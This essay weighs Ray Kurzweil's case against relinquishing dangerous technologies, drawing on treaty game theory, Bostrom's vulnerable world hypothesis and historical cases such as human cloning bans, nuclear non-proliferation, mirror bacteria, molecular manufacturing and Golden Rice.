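Kurzweil's warning of "economic suicide", which he repeated in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, applied to individuals and companies as well as nations. He had seen this kind of competition at his own company, Kurzweil Applied Intelligence, which sold speech-recognition software. Each slightly better version sold more. Once a new version came out, the previous one was worth perhaps a quarter of the price, and the company could not even give away the one before that. The three main surviving firms stayed close in quality, while others that fell behind, such as Speech Systems, went out of business.

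This is good evidence about what happens to a company that stops improving its product while its rivals continue, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a rule made every company stop. Customers could not then switch to a competitor's better product. Companies would lose the new sales they had hoped for, but none would go bankrupt because it had obeyed the rule and a competitor had not.

A simple game with invented numbers shows the difference. Two countries are deciding whether to develop a dangerous technology. If neither does, each scores 0, and if both do, each scores −1 because the danger outweighs the benefits. If only one develops it, that country scores 2 and the other scores −3. Each country scores higher by developing the technology whatever the other does, since 2 is better than 0 and −1 is better than −3. If both follow this reasoning, each scores −1, although each would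 have scored 0 if neither had developed it.

Now suppose the two countries sign a treaty. Inspectors catch a country that breaks it with probability *p*, and that country then incurs a penalty *F*. If the expected penalty, *p* × *F*, exceeds 2, each country does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Detection does not have to be perfect if the penalty is large enough. The competition Kurzweil described is real, but a treaty can change the incentives behind it.

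Kurzweil might reply that the game assumes, without showing, that both countries do better by holding back. If the technology brings enormous benefits and people can manage the danger, both countries would gain more by developing it together, and would have no reason to sign the treaty. The treaty also needs someone to impose the penalty, and few institutions can penalize a great power.

Relinquishment would be hardest to achieve in the armed forces. Kurzweil told Congress that the US Defense Department was already developing "smart dust", robots the size of insects or smaller that could be scattered over enemy territory to gather information. He thought that a country could respond to nanotechnology weapons only with its own. A government that accepts this will not stop developing them unless it is confident that its enemies have stopped too.

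The philosopher Max More made a broader argument from competition. His essay *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) was an early reply to Joy from the Extropy Institute, which hoped to use technology to overcome human limitations. More thought it obvious that six billion people would not agree to give up technologies offering great material, medical and military advantages. He pointed out that countries had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these were terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He put the chance of successful global relinquishment at "practically zero" and compared stopping alone to unilateral disarmament.

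More's nuclear example can support either side. Controls have plainly failed if success means that no additional country ever builds a bomb, but they have done much better if it means keeping the number of nuclear states small for several generations. More's argument depends on the strict standard because he feared that a few irresponsible groups with GNR weapons could do terrible harm. For a technology whose damage grows gradually with the number of users, a partly successful ban could still be very useful.

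In 2002 Bostrom drew a similar distinction, writing that a regulation some people break may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but that with nanobots that replicate in nature, "even a single breach could be terminal". He also expected countries to bargain over the terms of a treaty, and thought it might be impossible to buy the cooperation of all the irresponsible ones, even if the treaty would make everyone better off.

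Bostrom imagined that a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, that dangerous replicators would be much easier to make than defences, and that others would soon catch up because most of the research was public. He thought governments should then agree on temporary limits and thorough monitoring. If persuasion failed, they should use or threaten force against any country that refused to join. This is a way to overcome competition without a world dictatorship, but it could mean starting a war over a danger that nobody had yet seen.

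The Cold War illustrates how slow agreement can be. As Bostrom noted in 2019, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them. Scrapping most of their weapons would have made them safer and saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. Competition between suspicious rivals makes broad bans unlikely, but it does not prove them impossible, and other disarmament treaties have had more success.

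### Enforcement and surveillance

Max More called Joy's idea of relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" if it relied on everyone's agreement, and said that enforcing it would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". Some people would ignore a voluntary ban, and making it compulsory would work only by taking away everyone's freedom.

Most laws fall between these extremes. Governments inspect food factories, license doctors and punish people who sell untested medicines, and few citizens consider this dystopian. More's dilemma is convincing only if a ban must stop every violation and violations could happen almost anywhere. More gives little argument for its dystopian half. He announced a third objection, that relinquishment would bring authoritarian control and still fail, but left it for a separate response.

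The burden of enforcing a ban depends on what inspectors have to watch. To prevent the easy bomb in Bostrom's story, the police would have to watch everyone who owned a battery. Real nuclear inspectors can concentrate on reactors, enrichment plants and stocks of dangerous material. Enforcing a ban on replicators might be easy as long as the work required a large laboratory, but intolerable if anyone could do it at home. Kurzweil did not estimate the burden for any of these cases. His remark about totalitarianism concerned a halt to all the GNR technologies at once. To apply it to a single field, he had to assume that the field cannot be separated from the rest.

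He also thought a totalitarian world was unlikely, because decentralised communication helps people resist governments. For example, he credited a secret network of fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers with defeating the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. Bostrom's 2019 paper describes how similar technology could help a government instead. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI programs check the recordings for suspicious behaviour and alert officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimated that if this cost $140 per person a year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than one per cent of its economic output.

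The Panopticon makes it more plausible that someone could enforce a totalitarian ban, but it also shows why Kurzweil would find the necessary surveillance unacceptable. Yet Kurzweil's own plans also involved considerable surveillance. He wanted the police to use computers to look for threats and health authorities to test random blood samples around the world for unknown pathogens. Once people had software running in their bodies and brains, he expected governments to have "a legitimate need on occasion" to monitor it. He wanted safeguards against abuse and hoped for a middle way between security and privacy, which someone proposing a limited ban can also hope for.

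Bostrom made the comparison more difficult with what he called the vulnerable world hypothesis. It states that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". By this condition he meant a world with three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
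- No institution can reliably solve global problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom counted as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He thought it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis was false, though he did not claim that it was true.

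Bostrom thought that if a discovery let almost anyone kill millions of people, governments might need near-total surveillance to prevent disaster. Kurzweil had warned that broad relinquishment would require a totalitarian state, but in this case continuing to develop technology might require something close to one. The threat to freedom would then count against both policies, and people would have to compare how much surveillance each needed and for how long. A ban on a few dangerous lines of research might need less surveillance if it postponed the discovery.

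Kurzweil's best answer is that better defences would make such surveillance unnecessary. Bostrom allowed for this, saying that a period of vulnerability ends when people can afford to prevent the damage, but he warned that some weapons may have no adequate defence. He also didn't endorse the Panopticon, writing that strong surveillance could protect despots and silence unpopular opinions, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone replace it.

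He also came close to Kurzweil's view of the most extreme kind of relinquishment. He argued that stopping technological development altogether would require an end to nearly all inventive activity, which he called hardly realistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he did not think narrower restraint was hopeless. He thought people should discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not make up for an easier route to the bomb.

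### Eventual arrival and delay

Many people find relinquishment pointless because they think someone will eventually develop the technology anyway. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, stated this idea precisely as the technological completion conjecture. It holds that "if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

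On this view, neglected technologies become easier to develop. A government may refuse to fund a line of research, but scientists elsewhere improve their instruments and general understanding until a tiny effort is enough to finish the work. Someone may also reach the same capability by another route. This helps explain how the many small steps Kurzweil describes could defeat a ban that blocked only one of them.

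Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that people never reached it, however long they tried. Or people might never develop a technology that they were able to develop, even though science in general continued. A permanent ban on one field would be an example of the second, so Kurzweil would be assuming his conclusion if he used the conjecture to prove that permanent bans fail. The conjecture also does not imply that people will use every capability they obtain.

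Even if the conjecture is true, it does not rule out delay. Suppose people would build a dangerous machine in 2040 without any restraint and in 2070 with a ban. The conjecture would be true in both cases, because people eventually build the machine. To show that delay is impossible, someone would also have to show that a ban would not change the date.

In his other arguments, Kurzweil assumes that people can delay technology. He complained that American regulators held up new health technologies for five to ten years, and that Greenpeace and other campaigners had delayed golden rice by at least five. He thought such delays caused a great deal of suffering. If opponents of genetically modified crops could delay a useful product, opponents of a dangerous one might be able to delay it too. He could reply that golden rice needed government approval, which a terrorist would not seek. That is a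 good reply for secret weapons programmes, but a much weaker one for the companies and universities that do most of the research.

Whether a delay is useful depends on what people do with it. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while postponing biological weapons for as long as possible. People who accept that every possible technology will arrive can still try to change the order. Bostrom added that governments might get better at handling dangerous inventions over time, which would make a later arrival safer even without a specific defence.

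Changing the order in which technologies arrive can also mean speeding some of them up. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He thought it could help people develop defences against nanobots, whereas nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. Kurzweil also relied on technologies arriving in a particular order. He expected nanobots to protect people from engineered viruses in the 2020s, and strong AI to protect them later from hostile nanobots. If either defence is late, people are exposed to the danger for longer, so his optimism depends on when the defences arrive as well as on whether they eventually work.

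A delay would reduce that danger only if it postponed the weapon more than the defence. If people could make a weapon in 2040 but not defend against it until 2050, they would be vulnerable for ten years. A ban that postponed only the weapon by five years would cut that gap to five years. A ban on the whole field that postponed both by five years would leave the gap at ten years, although it would start later. A ban that delayed the defence more than the weapon would widen the gap. Kurzweil feared that a broad ban would do this, which could be a strong reason to reject one, but his argument assumes that delay is possible.

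## Technologies that were given up or held back

Kurzweil claims that people cannot give up a whole field of technology. A historical counterexample should involve a technology that people could have built and had good reason to want, and the restraint should have been broad. Few cases meet all three conditions, but some that meet only one or two are still relevant to particular versions of the claim.

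### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned an adult sheep. The lamb, Dolly, was the only live birth from 277 attempts. Governments soon began to ban human cloning. Most countries, including Germany, France and Canada, now ban it outright, according to the Canadian site thecis.ca (2025). The site attributes the bans to ethical, religious and social concerns and reports that they had wide public support. The United States has no federal ban, though some states have their own.

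Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, claimed in December 2002 to have produced one but never provided evidence. The obstacle is probably no longer just technical, since Chinese scientists reported in 2018 that they had cloned two macaque monkeys.

The restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted almost thirty years without a binding world treaty or a totalitarian government. It is also narrow. Scientists still clone animals, and in some countries they may clone human embryos for stem cells, as long as nobody tries to bring one to birth. The case therefore supports the narrow prohibitions Kurzweil favoured but provides little evidence about the broad ones he rejected.

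Cloning also offered little to anyone who might have broken the rules. A few infertile couples or bereaved parents might have wanted it, but armies did not need it, and companies would not lose customers to rivals by doing without it. The most obvious danger was to the child, so the procedure was hard to defend even for people with no religious objection.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

Kurzweil thought armed forces would be the least willing to give anything up, and nuclear weapons offered them far more than cloning offered anyone. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 1975 there were at most seven: five countries with declared arsenals, India, which had tested a device, and Israel, which was widely believed to have the bomb. By 2018 the number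 had risen only to nine, and South Africa had built six bombs and dismantled them.

Max More complained in his Extropy Institute essay that prevention had failed for "nuclear weapons technology". If he meant knowledge and equipment, he was right, because many more countries have reactors and capable nuclear engineers than the nine that have nuclear weapons. But this makes the small number of arsenals more impressive. Japan and Germany could almost certainly build a bomb and have chosen not to. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas estimated that states had undertaken or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and noted that they abandoned most of them. Some of these were probably never serious, because the count includes programmes that states only considered.

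The difference between Kennedy's forecast and the outcome doesn't measure how well treaties worked. He described what might happen "unless we are successful", and he had a reason to stress the danger because he was seeking a ban on nuclear tests. Some countries also held back from building nuclear weapons because the United States had promised to defend them, if necessary with its own. Their restraint depended on another country's arsenal, so it is poor evidence that every country would give up nuclear weapons together.

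Governments did discuss something closer to that in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would then give up its own bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons AI researchers take from this history, reports that most draw cautionary ones from the failure. One is that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, blame the timing as well. When six governments agreed in January 1946 to seek a United Nations commission on atomic energy, the United States had already used the bomb, and many countries did not want to rule out having one.

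The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, required less. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, and the others kept their right to civil nuclear power in return for accepting inspections. Some other countries still acquired nuclear weapons, but this fine-grained restraint worked among armed rivals and without a world government. It therefore counts against Kurzweil's prediction that states will not forgo a weapon their rivals might build, but only for weapons that require rare materials and large plants.

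### Japan and the gun

Writers on technological restraint often cite Japan's turn away from firearms, which Maas describes as a 250-year ban. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers for the country's civil wars. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who took power in the early 1600s, restricted gunmaking to licensed smiths and then ordered few guns. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese firearms were far behind Western ones. Noel Perrin made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) and argued that a country can choose to return to an older technology.

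Historians of Japan have challenged this account. In a 2009 article, David Howell showed that villagers owned many guns throughout the period and used them against the boar and deer that ate their crops. The authorities licensed these guns and did not try to get rid of them. Samurai also continued to study gunnery. On this view, the Japanese never gave up the gun, but had little reason to buy more guns or improve them once their wars ended.

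The second account fits the evidence better, since a government trying to abolish guns would be unlikely to have licensed farmers to use them. The shoguns did restrict weapons manufacture for more than two centuries, but they ran an authoritarian state and faced no serious foreign threat for most of that time. Japan began to rearm with modern weapons soon after the American ships arrived. This is consistent with what Kurzweil said about competition and political freedom, so the case is a poor counterexample to his claim.

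### The campaign against mirror bacteria

Scientists are trying to stop anyone from making mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. These bacteria would consist of mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and many biologists fear that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to stop them. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in *Science*. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), they urged that nobody create such organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

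According to Cuéllar and colleagues, several scientists who now oppose making mirror bacteria had previously pursued that goal. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reported in July that the European Union, the United States and China had all funded related projects, some as recently as 2019, but that no group was known to be working on one.

Giving up mirror bacteria seems to sacrifice little. They might produce mirror-image molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can already make such molecules without them. Creating the bacteria would also be slow and expensive. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) estimated that it was ten to thirty years away, and Cuéllar and colleagues thought an investment of $500 million to $1 billion might bring it closer.

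Enforcement is still weak. Two funders, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have ruled out paying for attempts to create mirror organisms, according to ECOticias. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reported. In July 2026 a moratorium and a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention were both still proposals. The United Nations' scientific advisory board had warned in March that the ability to create mirror life was growing.

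Scientists also disagree about which earlier steps to forbid, because some components of a mirror cell would be useful on their own. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that studies mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome". Joy's essay left the same problem unsolved for replicators. At a 2026 panel, Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping global frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), a position Kurzweil would probably have shared.

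The biochemist David Perrin thinks the evidence that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems is weak, and expects them to be much less of a threat than drug-resistant germs. If he is right, scientists will have lost little by waiting. The campaign is only two years old, and nobody can yet break the rule it proposes. It shows that researchers can agree to abandon a goal early, but their agreement has not been tested at a time when a single laboratory could do the work cheaply. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that lasting prevention would need the cooperation of rival scientific powers, especially China.

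### Molecular manufacturing without a ban

Kurzweil's own example was nanotechnology, which no government banned. In 2003 he told Congress that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s, and he described a coming "golden age" in which people could make virtually any product for pennies per pound and keep their bodies healthy indefinitely. He also said there was by then a consensus that building things with molecular assemblers was feasible.

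Some of the nanotechnology Kurzweil forecast has arrived. Computer chips have parts far smaller than 100 nanometres, and the Pfizer and Moderna covid vaccines used tiny fatty particles to carry their genetic instructions into cells. Three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize for designing molecular machines, although these are much simpler than an assembler. Even in this loose sense, most technology is still not nanotechnology, unless every product that contains a chip counts. There are still no general-purpose assemblers, and doctors do not send repair robots through the bloodstream. Kurzweil spoke of "the 2020s and beyond", so he has some time left, but the part of his forecast that worried Joy is well behind schedule.

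There was no consensus in 2003. That same month, Eric Drexler published an open letter to Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Smalley had argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that self-replicating assemblers were impossible. He first calculated how long a single assembler would take, to show why enormous numbers would be needed. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms. An assembler that placed a billion atoms a second would need 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 19 million years, to place them all. Drexler and his colleagues thought a million atoms a second was more realistic, which would raise the time to 19 billion years.

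Smalley then made two objections to the machine itself. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, so an assembler would need many "fingers" to control them. Because the fingers are made of atoms too, they would not all fit. The atoms would also stick to the fingers, so the machine often could not release them in the right place. Drexler and his colleagues replied that many reactions involve only two reactants, and that a machine can hold one still while it moves the other. They pointed out that every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by joining amino acids in a precise order without such fingers.

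By December 2003, when *Chemical & Engineering News* printed his final exchange with Drexler, Smalley accepted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he thought such machines needed water and so could never make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his design guided molecules mechanically and needed no liquid, and he accused Smalley of refuting a machine that Drexler had never proposed. Smalley accused Drexler and his followers of frightening children.

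Kurzweil declared Drexler the winner. Drexler had a good answer to the argument about fingers, but showing that people could build an assembler required much more. The writer Steven Edwards noted that Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* described a robot arm of four million atoms without specifying which atoms or how anyone would put them together. The debate ended with no experiment that could settle it.

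The dispute mattered because the US government was deciding what to fund. The House version of the research bill discussed at Kurzweil's hearing called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The law Congress passed later in 2003 instead called for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them. In 2006 a National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well Drexler's systems would perform, and recommended funding experiments. The government went on to spend tens of billions of dollars on nanotechnology, but very little of it on assemblers.

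Drexler blamed the "dangerous illusion" that his idea was infeasible. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig suspected that leading scientists wanted the public to regard dangerous nanotechnology as science fiction so that it would not threaten billions of dollars in funding for other nanotechnology research. In his 2001 article, Smalley did mention Joy's essay when describing the fears he wanted to dispel. If Lessig was right, Joy's warning helped hold back molecular manufacturing by making it an embarrassment to the rest of the field.

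Funding probably explains only part of the failure. Other governments' nanotechnology programmes did not produce an assembler either, and neither did private investment. The software entrepreneur James von Ehr founded Zyvex in 1997 to build one, but the company turned to selling materials and instruments. The work was extremely difficult and offered few products to sell along the way, so it needed a funder willing to wait for decades. The US government could have been that funder, but the project might have failed even with its support.

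This history counts against Kurzweil's argument that many small steps make nanotechnology inevitable. Researchers took many such steps over two decades without producing an assembler, because nobody sustained the particular work it required. Molecular manufacturing could evidently stall while the rest of nanotechnology advanced. But nobody had a working assembler to give up, so the history does not show that a ban would hold once the technology was close and people badly wanted it.

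### Searching for cases systematically

Famous examples may give a misleading picture, so some researchers have tried to collect cases more methodically. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did this in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies if someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. A company that drops a product because it is too expensive would not count. The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related work, then chose promising ones to study.

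AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three studies by Jeffrey Heninger. The first concerns geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by methods such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, but climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. The second concerns nuclear power. Italy banned it, and by this account American safety rules made it ten times as expensive to build. The third concerns human challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have brought covid vaccines more than a month earlier.

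These figures are rough. AI Impacts puts the annual cost of forgoing nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars for some countries, but the table in its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives $1 billion to $10 billion. The group also admits that it's unclear who was tempted to pursue these technologies, which is a more serious weakness. Society would have gained from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer might not have sold many more doses. A benefit spread over millions of people puts much less pressure on a ban than the same benefit would if one company could collect it.

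The studies describe how restraint can work without a police state. Regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they tend to refuse. Companies obey partly because defying medical or nuclear rules would ruin their reputations. In small scientific communities, a few respected people can strongly influence whether research is held back or pursued. After one such person broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

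Nuclear power is the closest of these cases to broad relinquishment, because the restraint affected an entire industry. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that someone in 1978 would have been astonished to learn that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. Utilities finished some reactors they had already begun, but the industry that many people had expected to power the future stopped growing while computing and medicine advanced quickly. This happened without Americans giving up technology as a whole or living under a dictatorship. However, they could burn coal and gas instead, and other countries continued to build reactors.

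Maas collected far more cases under looser criteria. He included technologies that people delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt for any reason, and he says his ratings of how strong the restraint was are subjective. *Paths Untaken* lists nuclear-powered aircraft, Soviet plans for an early internet, and Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas found that governments often stopped because a project seemed too expensive or unlikely to work, or because officials were fighting each other. They seemed to act out of real concern about risks, treaties, public pressure or their standing abroad in only "a few cases".

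*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) used a public database of AI incidents to examine 91 AI systems that organisations abandoned between 2016 and 2025. Legal or regulatory concerns contributed in 38 cases, and technical or other development problems in 26. Organisations had already released 77 of the 91 systems before abandoning them. The law can evidently make companies withdraw systems they have already paid for, but the companies remained free to build other AI systems, so these withdrawals were much narrower than giving up a whole field.

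### The limits of the evidence

That study probably found a high share of released systems because it drew its cases from an incident database, and a system that a company cancels quietly during development rarely causes an incident. Historians have a similar problem on a larger scale, since a weapon that a committee rejected may leave only a memo, far less evidence than the atomic bomb left. Maas concludes that people underestimate how often restraint has happened, and thinks even his own list may be too short.

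Someone looking for restraint may have the opposite bias and count any unused technology as an example of it. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after the 1900s to a preference for petrol cars, which seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. But early batteries stored little energy, so drivers who wanted to travel far had a practical reason to prefer petrol. He also includes the flying shuttle, a weaving device that appeared in 1733 after five thousand years of weaving. It apparently came so late because nobody had thought of it, rather than because anyone had held it back.

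It is also hard to tell whether a technology has been abandoned or only delayed. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think". Maas listed this in 2022 among abandoned technologies, but AI companies have since built much of what the programme was meant to produce. The ban on human cloning has lasted almost thirty years and might end next year or never, so it is what statisticians call a censored observation, one that stops before the outcome is known. Such cases are evidence that people can delay a technology, but they don't refute the claim that every ban eventually fails.

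Finally, the cases in both collections show that restraint is possible and suggest what helps it, but they don't show how likely the next attempt is to work. Both projects looked for successes, and calculating a success rate would also require counting the attempts that failed.

### Conditions under which restraint held

The table sets out what held each technology back and what someone would have gained by going ahead anyway.

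| Case | Breadth | Who held it back | Gain from going ahead alone | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Fine-grained | Legislatures and doctors | Small | Since the late 1990s |
| Nuclear weapons in additional states | Fine-grained | Inspectors, allies and the states themselves | Large for some states | Since 1970, with exceptions |
| Military firearms in Japan | Fine-grained and disputed | The shogunate | Small in peacetime | More than 200 years |
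| New nuclear plants in the US | Broad, but in one country | Regulators and public opposition | Moderate, with other fuels available | About 45 years |
| Geoengineering | Broad | Scientists and activists | Large in total but hard for one party to collect | Research taboo until 2006; still unused |
| Mirror bacteria | Fine-grained | Scientists and some funders | Small | Since 2024 |
| Molecular manufacturing | Broad, but not by design | Sceptical scientists and funders | Uncertain and distant | More than 20 years |

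Restraint lasted most easily where nobody could gain much by breaking it. This may be because the technology had little use, as with mirror bacteria, or because people could get most of the benefit another way, as Americans did with coal and gas. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Countries had much to gain from them, but the difficulty of hiding the work and allies' offers of protection to countries that held back partly offset the temptation.

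Technologies were also easier to give up early in their development. Biologists could abandon mirror bacteria with little loss because few had built careers on the idea and no company was selling the product. Maas found that countries and institutions were more likely to give up a technology voluntarily when it would take a long time to develop and yield no profitable products along the way. Molecular manufacturing fits this description closely. So did the most ambitious AI research in the early 1990s, but AI now earns money at every stage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that past cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful before it becomes dangerous enough to stop.

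Most of the restraints also depended on a few people whose cooperation everyone else needed, such as regulators, research funders or suppliers of nuclear fuel. These people could refuse a licence or a grant without monitoring the whole population. Kurzweil's argument is most convincing for a technology that makes money at every step, gives armies an advantage and needs only ordinary equipment. None of the cases in the table had all three features, so they do not test his prediction about such a technology.

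## The claim that cures and abundance would be lost

Suppose that governments could enforce a ban on a whole field. Kurzweil would still oppose it, because he thought it would abandon the people whom the field could have helped. Kurzweil told Congress that the suffering still in the world created "a moral imperative" to continue. In his 2005 chapter, he asked whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that society was cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the same technology. His argument has four steps:

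1. Disease, poverty and pollution still cause enormous suffering.
2. Only further technology can relieve that suffering on a large scale.
3. The helpful and harmful uses of a field depend on the same research.
4. Giving up the field therefore abandons the people it would have helped.

The first step is true, since about 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease. Kurzweil supported the second with history, telling Congress that life expectancy was 37 years in 1800. That is about right for western Europe, but historians' estimates for the whole world are closer to 30. Clean water, better food, vaccines and antibiotics have since more than doubled life expectancy. This increase shows that earlier technologies saved a great many lives, which Joy accepted, but it doesn't show that any particular new field will do the same.

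The word "only" is also too strong. The share of people in extreme poverty fell from more than a third in 1990 to less than a tenth by 2019, largely because China and other poor countries reformed their economies and adopted technologies that rich countries already had. No country has a cure for Alzheimer's disease that others could adopt, so Kurzweil's second step is much stronger for untreatable diseases than for poverty.

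On the third step, Kurzweil said that techniques that could save millions of people from cancer might also help a terrorist build a pathogen. This is true of general methods such as gene editing. It is less true of particular projects, since an experiment to make influenza more contagious does little for cancer patients. A ban harms only the people who needed the specific research it stops.

### Heart disease and drug approval

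Kurzweil wrote that the United States loses a million lives for each year that it delays treatments for heart disease. American death records for 2003 list about 685,000 deaths from heart disease, and about 910,000 from all diseases of the heart and blood vessels, including strokes. His figure is slightly higher than the wider total, which implies that the delayed treatments would have prevented every one of those deaths.

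Real treatments save far fewer lives than Kurzweil's figure suggests. In 1981 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug timolol for people who had survived a heart attack. Officials estimated that it would save up to 10,000 lives a year. That is a strong reason to avoid even a year's delay, but it is about a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure.

The agency usually takes about a year or less to review a finished application. Trials in patients take up most of the rest of the five to ten years that Kurzweil complained about. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, often because they don't work or aren't safe.

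Heart medicine provides an example of what can happen without such trials. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors encainide or flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats, because doing so seemed likely to prevent sudden death. The FDA had approved both drugs before anyone had tested whether they saved these patients' lives. Researchers later ran a trial that divided about 1,500 patients into two roughly equal groups. In the group taking the drugs, 63 patients died, compared with 26 in the placebo group.

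Kurzweil was right that deaths caused by waiting for a treatment attract less attention than deaths caused by a new one. But a fair count of the deaths caused by delay would subtract the patients whom untested treatments would have killed. It would also separate delays that produce information from delays in which an application is only waiting for someone to review it.

### Golden Rice

Kurzweil's most detailed example of a benefit held back was Golden Rice, which contains beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. He wrote in 2005 that half a million children went blind each year from lack of the vitamin, and that about seven ounces of the rice a day would supply all a child needs. He cited a warning by Patrick Moore, a Greenpeace co-founder who had turned against the group's position, that the campaigners' delay of at least five years would blind millions more children.

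Half a million children a year for five years is 2.5 million. To prevent millions of cases, the rice would have had to be ready immediately and reach nearly every child at risk, including children in parts of Africa where people mostly eat maize.

Golden rice was not ready in 2000. The version that European scientists announced that year contained about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene and related substances per gram, so seven ounces (about 200 grams) would have provided 320 micrograms. Nutritionists commonly assume that the body needs 12 micrograms of beta-carotene to make one of vitamin A. At that rate, the serving would have supplied about 27 micrograms of vitamin A, less than a tenth of the 300 that a toddler needs each day. In 2005, researchers at the seed company Syngenta reported a version with up to 23 times as much beta-carotene and related substances. Kurzweil's claim is plausible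 for that version, but farmers could not have planted it in 2000.

Plant breeders then had to move the new trait into varieties that Asian farmers grow. The first candidate yielded less than ordinary rice in field trials, so they switched to another. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied the project in the Philippines, found little support in 2016 for the claim that activists caused the delay. Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, mostly blamed regulation, which he thought had delayed the rice by about ten years.

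In 2006 Alexander Stein, H.P.S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim calculated that Golden Rice could reduce the harm from vitamin A deficiency in India by between 9 and 59 per cent, depending on how many people ate it and how much beta-carotene it contained. In the optimistic case, it would save almost 40,000 lives a year. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade of delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India. However, they treated the rice as available since the early 2000s, so they attributed to opponents some losses from years when breeders were still trying to make it work.

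Such estimates also depend on what else governments do. Among young children in the Philippines, vitamin A deficiency fell from about 40 per cent in 2003 to about 15 per cent in 2008 without Golden Rice. The government was giving out vitamin A capsules and requiring manufacturers to add the vitamin to some foods. By 2013 the rate had risen to about 20 per cent, so even with these measures there was still much deficiency that Golden Rice could have reduced.

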